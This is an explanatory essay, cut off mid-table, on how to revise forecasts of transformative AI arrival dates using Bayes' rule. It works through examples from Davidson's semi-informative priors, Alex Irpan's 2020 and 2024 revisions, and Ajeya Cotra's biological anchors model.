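# Updating forecasts of transformative AI arrival dates in response to surprising research progress

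## Arrival-date forecasts and what new evidence does to them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, but many people have to plan around the date, and some researchers and forecasting groups publish probabilities for it. An arrival-date forecast is a probability distribution over the year in which a stated AI milestone is first reached. People in the field usually call these forecasts "timelines".

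Forecasters revise these distributions often, sometimes by decades. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models AI progress, put his median date for AI at the level of top human experts at 2060 in 2021, 2032 in December 2024 and 2035 in November 2025, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Test scores that rose faster than he expected explain part of the first shift. Corrections to one forecasting model and early results from its successor explain much of the second. How far a surprising result should move such a date can be worked out with a short probability calculation.

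### Reading the curve

A forecast of the arrival year T is a cumulative curve, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), which gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by the end of year t. The curve never falls, and it may level off below 100% because the milestone may never arrive. Forecasters usually quote only a few points on it. The median is the year the curve crosses 50%, and an 80% interval runs from the year it crosses 10% to the year it crosses 90%. The mode is the single most probable year, where the curve rises most steeply.

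These numbers can differ widely because arrival cannot be earlier than today but can be very late. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague of Lifland's, published a curve for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) read from it a mode of 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Quoting either 2028 or 2030 would be correct, but would leave out the chance of at least 10% that Kokotajlo gave to arrival after 2050. He has since moved to earlier dates.

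Newspapers have measured changes in forecasts by comparing different kinds of estimate. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI appears in 2027, their modal year. Their medians were later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. After the group released a new model at the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian and several other papers had measured the "delay" from the old mode to the new model's output with median parameters. That output is the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median, and it can differ considerably from the median of many simulated runs. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

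The curve also contains a chance of arrival for each year, given that the milestone has not arrived before. Statisticians call this the hazard:

h(t) = [F(t) − F(t − 1)] / [1 − F(t − 1)]

Ord's reading of Kokotajlo's curve gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. If the current term ends in January 2029 with no arrival, the next term's chance becomes 35 out of the remaining 72 points, or 49%. If that term also ends with no arrival, the following term's chance is 13 out of 37, or 35%. The chance per term therefore rises and then falls. A forecaster with a curve of this shape believes that if transformative AI has not arrived by 2033, the problem is probably harder than it looked.

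### Which milestone, and on what conditions

An arrival date means little unless the forecaster defines what is arriving. Most published forecasts concern something narrower than transformative AI. Surveys of AI researchers cover high-level machine intelligence. The AI Futures Project uses its own milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the Automated Coder, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

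| Milestone | The point at which |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches people at nearly all cognitive work (definitions vary) |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
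| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The Automated Coder concerns one occupation, while HLMI concerns all occupations, including manual ones. Two people who expect the same events over the next thirty years could still give dates decades apart if one is forecasting the first milestone and the other the second. Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it had aims its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The same essay quotes a median of 2032 from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. To tell which of them expected faster progress, a reader would also need to know how long each thought it would take to get from Patel's milestone to Ord's.

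A commenter on Ord's essay asked for a definition that anyone could check, because people will argue for years about whether an AI "could take over". Ord replied that a checkable milestone, such as AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, has its own problems. The forecast would depend on the hardest last 1% of those jobs, some of which people may keep for reasons of legal responsibility, and the forecaster would still have to guess how that date relates to the one that matters for planning. I think both are right, and in practice comparisons between forecasts should use one definition.

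 Within a single comparison, at least, the definition has to stay put.

A forecast date depends as much on the conditions it assumes as on how the event is defined. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) admits that the group had never made clear whether its dates were for the world as it is actually expected to go, including government intervention, or for one in which AI companies move as fast as technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had been assuming the second, and from August 2026 all of them do. That assumption by itself tends to make dates earlier than they would be in an unconditional forecast.

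Forecasters also differ in whether they report a model's output or their all-things-considered view, which allows for other people's opinions and the chance that the model is wrong. In April 2025, two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder, while Lifland's all-things-considered median was 2030. The intervals may not be comparable either. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* uses guessed 80% intervals for researchers who had published other kinds of ranges.

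### Bayes' rule in odds form

Once the milestone is fixed, Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision. Its handiest form uses odds. For two hypotheses H1 and H2 and an observation E, as Soares (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, writes it:

P(H1) / P(H2) × P(E | H1) / P(E | H2) = P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E)

The vertical bar means "given". The first fraction is the prior odds, what the forecaster believed before the observation. The second is the likelihood ratio, how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Their product is the posterior odds, what the forecaster should believe afterwards.

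A forecaster might consider three hypotheses about when transformative AI will arrive: before 2030 (short), from 2030 to 2044 (medium), and in 2045 or later, or never (long). The priors are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. An AI system then completes research that most people thought was years off. The forecaster judges that the probability of such a result by this date was 0.5 under the short hypothesis, 0.2 under the medium one and 0.1 under the long one.

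The priors are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 and the likelihoods are in the ratio 5 : 2 : 1. Multiplying term by term gives 5 : 4 : 2, which adds up to 11, so the posteriors are 5/11, 4/11 and 2/11, or about 0.45, 0.36 and 0.18. If the forecaster spreads the medium probability evenly over its fifteen years, this one result moves the median more than nine years earlier, from early 2041 to late 2031.

If only the likelihoods change, to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4, the odds become 10 : 18 : 16, and the probability of the short hypothesis rises from 0.20 to only 0.23. The median moves by about a year, to the start of 2040.

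| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood, first case | Posterior | Likelihood, second case | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (before 2030) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Medium (2030–2044) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Long (2045 or later, or never) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

A result with likelihoods near one half is not very surprising. Dividing the second set of likelihoods by 100, to 0.005, 0.0045 and 0.004, makes the result far more surprising but leaves the posteriors unchanged, because only relative likelihoods enter the calculation, as the tutorial *Bayes' rule, odds form* points out. The forecaster would have given this result less than one chance in 200 but should still move the median by only a year. This can happen when a problem turns out to have an unexpected shortcut that was about as likely to exist whether transformative AI is near or far.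 How far the date should move depends on how much the result's probability differs between the short and long hypotheses, however improbable the result was overall.

The hard part is choosing the likelihoods, which no formula supplies. A forecaster who picks them after seeing the result can justify almost any revision, so it helps to write them down beforehand. Forecasters can also mistakenly count overlapping evidence more than once. If one new model breaks five records in a week, the forecaster cannot simply multiply five likelihood ratios, because a model good enough to break the first record would probably have broken the others under any of the hypotheses. The likelihood of each later record has to be estimated given the earlier ones.

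### If the surprise does not come

Before the result came in, the forecaster in the first case also knew what its absence would mean. The overall probability of the result was 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22, so the probability that it would not appear by that date was 0.78. In that case, the same rule gives posteriors of about 0.13, 0.41 and 0.46. The probability of the short hypothesis would fall by seven percentage points, and the median would move later, to the middle of 2043.

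The gain and the loss balance. A 22% chance of rising to 0.45 and a 78% chance of falling to 0.13 average out at 0.20, the prior. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave this law its usual name among AI forecasters:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by its probability, must equal the prior. If fast progress would shorten a forecast, its absence must lengthen it. The less likely outcome causes the larger revision, so an unlikely success shortens the forecast by more than a likely disappointment lengthens it. Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which both an evil life and a good life counted as proof of a woman's guilt, because witches were thought to feign virtue. A forecaster makes a milder form of the same mistake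 by moving the arrival date earlier when AI advances quickly but leaving it unchanged when AI advances slowly.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, moved toward later dates in 2025 even though progress had sped up. Greenblatt had thought very fast progress that year quite plausible, which might have meant AI with a time horizon of eight hours by August. Such an AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. This did not happen. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and roughly 210 days over the longer record, but the hypotheses with the earliest dates had predicted something faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) therefore lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. Greenblatt also saw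 a reasonable case that the steady trend made full automation by 2033 more likely, but thought that the missing jump outweighed it. The relevant comparison is with what each hypothesis predicted, and the previous year's pace matters only through its effect on those predictions.

The law applies to the probability of a fixed claim, such as "AGI by 2036". It does not quite apply to medians, which can be more likely to move one way than the other. It also allows a run of revisions in one direction, though the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats some such runs as a red flag.

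### Years that pass without arrival

The simplest evidence is that the milestone has not arrived yet. Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve put 28% of its probability before January 2029. If that date comes without arrival, the 28% is ruled out and the remaining 72% is scaled up to total 100%. The new median is then the date by which the old curve reached 64% (28% plus half of 72%), which is very early in 2033. The median was four or five years away when Kokotajlo published the curve, and three years later it would still be four years away, even if nothing else in the forecast had changed. When a forecast has a long right tail, its median should move somewhat later as years pass without arrival, though critics often mock forecasts that do this.

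Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, based an entire forecast on this kind of evidence in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He defines AGI as software that matches any person at practically every kind of cognitive work and costs no more than paying the person to do it. He then imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field. Each year this person learns how many researchers were at work, how much computing power they used, and that AGI has not been built. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

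Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance p of success, and every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). After 64 failed years, AGI would therefore have a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036.

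The rule's initial probabilities are too high. It gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is more than anyone at Dartmouth should have believed about such an ambitious project. The probabilities also depend on the length of a trial. The ten-year figure is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of trying. If it is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is

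1 / (N + n/v)

where v is the number of "virtual successes", a setting for how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. With N = 100 and v = 1, a hundred failures cut the yearly chance from 1/100 to 1/200. With v = 10 the same hundred failures cut it only to 1/110, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2022) works out. Davidson mostly uses v = 1.

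To choose N, Davidson looks at four reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build (eleven examples, with a median completion time of 75 years) and past technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson calls the arguments from all four fairly weak, and uses them to set a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for 1/N, with a central value of 1/300. After 64 failures, that central value gives a yearly chance of 1/364 and a chance of about 4% that AGI arrives in the sixteen years to 2036.

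By Bayes' rule, those 64 years of failure are only weak evidence about which first-trial probability in Davidson's range is right. With v = 1, the probability of n failures in a row is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). For 64 failures, this is 94% if the first-trial probability was 1/1000, 82% if it was 1/300 and 61% if it was 1/100, so the likelihood ratio between the two ends of the range is only about 1.5. For Laplace's starting value of one half, the probability is 1.5%, so the failures are strong evidence against starting that high. Davidson concludes that the absence of AGI so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. A forecaster would put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% only if they had expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

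Besides calendar years, Davidson counts as a trial each 1% increase in the total of researcher-years so far, and each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast in 2021, so many more trials fall before 2036, and the central estimates rise to 8% for researcher-years and 15% for computing power. Davidson then combines the three kinds of trial, giving each an initial weight of 30% and assigning the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI cannot be built. Updating these weights by Bayes' rule for the failures to date gives a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, so the median date is after 2100. Other inputs that Davidson finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18% by 2036.

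The assumption of a constant chance per trial is crude, since AGI may need several steps in sequence and may have had no real chance of arriving in the early years. Davidson tried models with such steps and found that after a few decades they agreed with the simple one to within a factor of two. More seriously, the framework excludes evidence about how close AI is to AGI and how quickly it is approaching. Davidson grants that some people consider this the most important evidence. In 2021 the omission probably made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. Later it could equally make them too low. With calendar-year trials, a year without AGI counts as a failed trial and lowers the yearly chance by the same amount, from 1/364 to 1/365, whether AI learns to write most of a company's software that year or learns nothing.

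Davidson meant the 8% probability of AGI by 2036 as a prior to revise with other evidence, which a forecaster can do using the odds form of Bayes' rule. Suppose the forecaster sees progress that is five times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The prior odds of 8 to 92 become 40 to 92, and the probability rises from 8% to about 30%.

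## Alex Irpan's revisions of 2020 and 2024

Under the odds form of Bayes' rule, dividing a forecaster's new odds for an event by their old odds gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence in between would need to have to justify the change. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who was then working on robot learning, made three forecasts of the same milestone between 2015 and 2024. He based all three on judgement, whereas the forecast that Ajeya Cotra revised in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* had started from a formal model.

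Irpan defines AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work, meaning 95% or more of it.

| Chance that AGI has arrived | 2015 forecast | 2020 forecast | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 25% | not given | not given | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) explained at length why the dates should be earlier, but warned readers not to expect an argument for the particular years, which came from "a gut feeling".

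### Irpan's reasons

In 2015 Irpan guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from more computing power and half from better algorithms. By 2020 Irpan had raised the share from computing power to 65%. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2, and was much more capable. Irpan saw no good reason to be confident that another hundredfold increase would make no important difference. Irpan thought a bigger role for computing power meant AGI would arrive earlier, because the size of the research community limits the supply of ideas, while consumers all over the world pay for faster chips.

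Irpan took a few years off the forecast to account for improvements in research tools. An essay by Yudkowsky had suggested that researchers notice how hard a problem is with their current tools, project that difficulty into the future, and forget that the tools will improve. Irpan had made this mistake in 2015. Small improvements also multiply, so if ten separate parts of the research process each get 1.26 times better, the whole process gets about ten times better.

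Irpan had expected the need for human-labelled data to hold the field back. The exponents in two studies that Irpan compared imply that a model ten times larger needs between five and fifty-five times as much data, and people cannot label data at that rate. Unsupervised learning removed this obstacle by letting models learn from unlabelled data. GPT-3 learned from ordinary web text by predicting what came next. Irpan thought unsupervised learning was still far from good enough, but closer than expected.

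The surprises pointed towards both earlier and later dates. Unsupervised learning had improved much faster than Irpan expected, and deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error, a little faster. Transfer learning, which uses what a model learned on one task to speed up learning another, had improved more slowly than expected. Irpan concluded that the 2015 forecast had been too confident and widened the gap between the 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35.

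By January 2024, scaling had become Irpan's main reason for revising his forecast. Irpan (2024) compared the hypothesis that bigger versions of current models are enough to reach AGI with the hypothesis that scaling will run out first and the field will have to find very different ideas, which would take a long time. He thought the evidence since 2020 favoured the first hypothesis, and he raised his estimate of the share of progress due to computing power to 80%.

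Irpan guessed in 2020 that giving GPT-3 anything like intentions would be much harder than it sounded, and did not foresee how few new ideas it would take to make a text predictor useful. OpenAI then found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters, further trained on examples of instructions and good responses, outperformed an untuned model with 175 billion. This finding made ChatGPT possible with the computing power of the time.

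Other developments had little effect on the 2024 dates. Tools had improved about as Irpan expected, although more research now used companies' paid model APIs. Irpan attributed the continued success of unsupervised learning to computing power and saw no significant advance in its algorithms. Specialised transfer-learning methods had fallen out of use because large models could handle many new tasks without them. Researchers had also learned that training smaller models on more data makes better use of a fixed amount of computing power. Irpan thought this had made products faster but had not changed the outlook for AGI much.

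### The size of the updates

In 2015, Irpan put the probability of AGI by 2045 at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. In 2020, Irpan put it at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, a ninefold increase in the odds. A single result would justify that increase if it had, for example, a 45% chance of appearing if AGI arrives by 2045 and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Three independent results, each about twice as probable in the first case as in the second, would also justify it.

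The evidence was probably not that strong. The surprises overlapped, because Irpan cited GPT-3 as an example of better unsupervised learning, as a sign of better tools, and as support for giving computing power a bigger role. The slow progress of transfer learning counted against the change. Irpan could have made the point about tools in 2015, without any new results, because it corrected an argument.

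Much of the factor of nine comes from the shape of the 2015 curve, which rose from 10% to 50% in five years and then took twenty more to reach 90%. Irpan called this shape "absurdly skewed". Sliding the curve five years earlier is enough to multiply the odds for 2045 by nine. Irpan called the 2020 change an adjustment of "a few years", which fairly describes the shift in the median. If Irpan's 2015 forecast had given 25% by 2045, with the same median of 2050, the move to 50% would have needed a likelihood ratio of three. It is worth checking how steep the old curve was at a given date before reading much into a large implied ratio.

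The 2024 revision raised the probability of AGI by 2035 from 10% to 25%, which tripled the odds from 1:9 to 1:3. The evidence had to be somewhat stronger than that, because more than three years had passed without AGI since the 2020 forecast. If the original 10% was spread evenly over the period to 2035, those years alone would have cut it to about 8%, and going from 8% to 25% multiplies the odds by nearly four.

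In 2020, as an exercise, Irpan assumed that AGI would come soon and described how that might happen. In this scenario, somebody builds a very useful product on a large language model, customers pay for it, the money buys more hardware for larger models, and research concentrates on the few methods that improve with scale. Irpan judged this unlikely because so much had to go right. In 2024, Irpan wrote that everything in the scenario that had seemed unlikely had come true.

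Irpan gave no likelihoods for the scenario, but plausible ones give a result close to the published forecast. If the scenario had a 60% chance given AGI by 2035 and a 15% chance otherwise, its overall probability in 2020 was about 20%, which fits the word "unlikely". The likelihood ratio is four, which raises the probability of AGI by 2035 from 8% to about 26%.

That is a generous reading, since the scenario only partly came true. In 2020 Irpan had imagined AI that hugely boosted productivity and earned a profit after training costs. In 2024 Irpan said that ChatGPT was not a huge productivity booster, though good enough for people to pay for, and guessed that most AI services were running at a loss to grow. A forecaster who thought the partial version had a 30% chance of happening even if AGI did not arrive by 2035 would get a ratio of two and a probability of about 15%. A rise to 25% is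 defensible, but it depends on likelihoods that Irpan never stated.

### Moving the early dates alone

Irpan kept his 90% date at 2070 in both revisions and left his median unchanged in 2024.

| AGI arrives | 2020 forecast | 2024 forecast | New divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 2036–2045 | 40% | 25% | 0.625 |
| 2046–2070 | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| After 2070, or never | 10% | 10% | 1 |

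By Bayes' rule, the numbers in the last column are proportional to how probable the evidence was in each case. The evidence would have to be four times as probable given AGI by 2035 as given AGI between 2036 and 2045, which is possible. But it would also have to be less probable given AGI between 2036 and 2045 than given that AGI never arrives. It is hard to think of a scaling success that meets this second condition.

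Irpan's explanation for leaving the later dates alone was that AGI will take a while if scaling stops and won't take that long if it continues. This can be turned into a calculation with two curves. Suppose that, if scaling is enough, AGI has a 55% chance of arriving by 2035, 80% by 2045 and 96% by 2070, and that if new ideas are needed the chances are 5%, 30% and 86%. A forecaster who gives the scaling hypothesis a 40% probability gets 25%, 50% and 90% for the three dates, which are exactly Irpan's 2024 figures. (The inputs are invented, and others would fit too.)

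With only a 20% probability on scaling, the same two curves give 15%, 40% and 88%. Doubling that probability to 40% adds ten percentage points by 2035 but only two by 2070, because most of the probability falls before 2070 under either hypothesis. The probability of early arrival can therefore change substantially while the 90% date hardly changes.

In this example, the chance of AGI by 2045 also rises by ten points, which moves the median from about 2050 to 2045. If Irpan had also added ten points to the 2020 estimate for 2045, the new median would have been about 2042. Irpan's unchanged median is hard to reconcile with the stated reason for the revision, unless the outlook without scaling had also worsened. Still, a three-year discrepancy is small for a forecast made by gut feeling.

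Later in 2024, OpenAI's o1, a model trained to generate long chains of reasoning before it answers, provided more evidence on the same question. In *Late o1 Thoughts*, Irpan (2024) discussed o1 as a new way to use computing power. An earlier study of the board game Hex had found that a player could reach the same strength with a tenth of the training if it used 15 times as much computing power during play. Because one calculation during play took so much less computing power than training, this trade saved a lot overall, though Irpan expected a much less favorable trade on messier problems. By Irpan's own two hypotheses, o1 should have raised the probability that scaling is enough. Irpan gave no new dates in that post or in *Eleven Years* (2026), which notes that AI shows no obvious signs of slowing down.

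### Readers' objections

One reader in an online discussion of the 2020 forecast found its shape odd. It put 10% of the probability in the first fifteen years and 40% in the next ten, so the chance per year jumped sixfold in 2035, from 0.7 percentage points to 4. The reader thought the chance of AGI by 2035 should be substantially higher. Another reader pointed out that Irpan had already admitted a similar problem in the 2015 forecast, but thought the correction did not go far enough.

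This was a good objection, and the 2024 forecast no longer has the problem. The chance it assigns to each year is about 2 percentage points until 2035, 2.5 points for the next decade and 1.6 points from then until 2070. Part of the revision may therefore have corrected the shape of the curve, as part of the 2020 revision did. One reader plotted the forecast, which made the flaw much easier to see, and another suspected that many people would change their own forecasts if they saw them on a graph.

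Another reader asked how Irpan could credit 65% of progress to computing power and still give AGI by 2035 only a 10% chance. By then, the reader expected, a dollar would buy 20 to 100 times as much computing power and training budgets could easily grow a thousandfold, a combined increase of 20,000 to 100,000 times. But computing power's share of progress is not enough to forecast a date without knowing how much progress is still needed. If some of the remaining 35% consists of essential ideas, extra hardware may not make up for them. The reader also thought Irpan relied too heavily on estimates of the human brain's computing power, although Irpan had explicitly rejected forecasts based on such estimates.

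The definition of AGI also drew criticism. It is unclear whether "95% of economically valuable work" refers to the jobs of 2020 or to those that exist when the AI arrives. The difference matters because machines already do more than 95% of the work that people did two hundred years ago, mostly farming, and people moved to other jobs. Irpan clarified in 2024 that AI would qualify by doing either 95% of everyone's work or all the work of 95% of people, but this does not settle which period's jobs count.

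Friends who read drafts of the 2024 post gave Irpan further reasons for doubt. One was that AI had recently been catching up with what existing ideas and hardware already allowed, so its recent pace would overstate its future pace. Irpan agreed that this happens, but replied that a forecaster can't use it to predict when the next opportunity to catch up will appear. Physical work was another difficulty, because it falls within the 95% and little robot data exists to train on. Irpan hoped that models could generate much of the missing data. The case for continued scaling also relied partly on model-generated data, because AI companies had already used most of the public internet.

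### What psychologists know about revising by judgement

Someone who revises a forecast by feel has no written likelihoods to check, and could easily change it too little or too much. The psychologist Ward Edwards concluded in 1968 that people tend to move their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, which is known as conservatism. In 1971, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the opposite error among researchers, who were too confident that findings from small samples would replicate.

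Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reported work with Dale Griffin that explains both results. They distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength and low weight. Tversky and Griffin argued that people focus too much on strength and too little on weight, which makes them overconfident when the evidence is striking but thin, and underconfident when it is unremarkable but plentiful. Edwards had typically shown people large samples of moderately strong evidence, and this account implies conservatism in such cases.

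An example with coloured balls shows the difference. One bag holds 60% red balls and 40% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws from it, putting each ball back. If the first three balls are all red, the likelihood ratio in favour of the mostly red bag is (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4, and the probability that this bag was picked is 77%. The probability is also 77% after 18 red balls and 15 blue, because only the difference between the two counts matters, even though three reds out of three look much more convincing.

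Tversky and Griffin also asked 111 students for the probabilities of twelve events in the next two weeks, such as a football team avoiding defeat in two games. Their average confidence was 77%, and they were right 62% of the time. Another 60 students predicted their own answers to a poll on social and political questions later in the term. Their average confidence was 81%, and they were right 87% of the time. People know a lot about their own opinions, so the evidence had more weight than they gave it. Forecasting AGI is more like the first task, and AGI forecasters can't learn from frequent results as weather forecasters do.

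A single impressive AI demonstration is often striking but unreliable evidence, because people share the best examples. In July 2020 a programmer showed GPT-3 producing the code for a web page layout from a plain description. Irpan found the range of such demonstrations astonishing, but had revised the forecast before they appeared and sensibly did not think GPT-3 alone justified a radical change. Irpan's neglect of tools in 2015 looks more like an underreaction, since tools improve through many small gains that nobody finds striking.

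*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined how good forecasters revise, using data from a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. It studied 515 people who forecast 481 questions, mostly about world politics, and could change their probabilities at any time. The paper measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for complete confidence in the right answer to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong one. To avoid judging people on the questions that revealed their habits, it measured revisions on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other.

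Forecasters who made small, frequent changes had an average score of 0.29, against 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones. Those who made large, frequent changes scored 0.37, and those who made small, infrequent ones scored 0.39. The average participant made two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters, who earned that title by finishing in the top 2% of a season, made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points.

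Those who took small steps did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed less correction, so other people would not necessarily improve by making smaller revisions. Frequent revisers became more accurate over time. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with smaller steps, accuracy fell. About 65% of participants would have scored better with larger steps and 25% with smaller ones. This mildly supports Edwards, although the average gain from larger steps was tiny. In a separate test, most people's forecasts moved too much over time, which suggests that people can underreact to important news and also overreact to noise.

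The organisers gave a random half of the participants an hour of training, which taught them to start from base rates and combine several sources but didn't tell them to make small revisions. The trained participants made revisions 12% smaller than other people's, and their forecasts were more accurate. The researchers estimated that the smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the gain in accuracy, with an uncertainty range from 9% to 55%.

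By these standards, Irpan's published forecasts for 2045 look like those of someone who revises rarely and by large amounts. His probability rose 40 points after five years, then stayed the same at the next update. The comparison is loose, because half of the tournament's questions closed within 81 days, and the researchers warned that their results may not apply where a few large pieces of news decide the outcome, as in drug trials. Irpan may also have changed his views privately between posts. But spreading the same ninefold change in odds over five annual revisions would have taken the probability from 10% through 15%, 21%, 29% and 39% to 50%, with no step larger than 11 points. Annual figures, each with a sentence of explanation, would also have shown how much of the change came from the success of larger models and how much from second thoughts about tools.

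## Ajeya Cotra's revision of the biological anchors forecast

Anyone who disagrees with a model's forecast can change one input and see how far the date moves, which wasn't possible with Irpan's dates because they came from a gut feeling. Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model of this kind in 2020, and it put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander traced most of the model's error to a single growth rate.

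### How the model produced a date

Cotra asked in which year an AI project could first afford the computation to train a transformative model. She defined this as a single model that, run in many copies, would raise economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, a tenfold increase like that of the industrial revolution. She measured computation in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

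Cotra first estimated how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody had trained such a model, so she looked at how much computation it took to produce a human brain. She called each of the several possible answers a biological anchor. Epoch AI summarises them as follows.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
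| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-level processing, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, horizon of 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, horizon of 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

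The last 10% of the weight went to the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

For the three horizon anchors, which carry most of the weight, the training computation is

C = F × H × D

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much data as a person does in one second. D is the number of data points. H, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds must pass before anyone can tell whether a change to the model helped. H is about one second for a model that predicts the next word. If a model must master an unfamiliar skill within each training example, H could be as long as a person takes to learn that skill. Cotra considered H the largest uncertainty in the forecast.

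In the second step, Cotra estimated when someone could afford that much computation. She assumed that its price would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years for most anchors, up to a limit. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would climb quickly to about $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

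Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that, as prices fell, a billion dollars would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ in 2025. For the medium-horizon anchor, better algorithms would by then have cut the training requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to about 5 × 10³³, still 13 million times more than a billion dollars would buy. The three trends together shrink this gap by a factor of 2.6 each year, so training becomes affordable after about 17 years, around 2042, or slightly later once algorithms reach their limit.

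Running the same calculation over the whole distribution gave an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were somewhat too high for early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then.

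### The changes of 2022

In 2020 Cotra's own probabilities were close to the model's output. Two years later she published new ones.

| Chance of transformative AI | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 35% | not given | 2036 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

For 2036 the probability went from 15% to 35%, which roughly triples the odds. Cotra listed the reasons, and they are of different kinds.

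| Change | Kind | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
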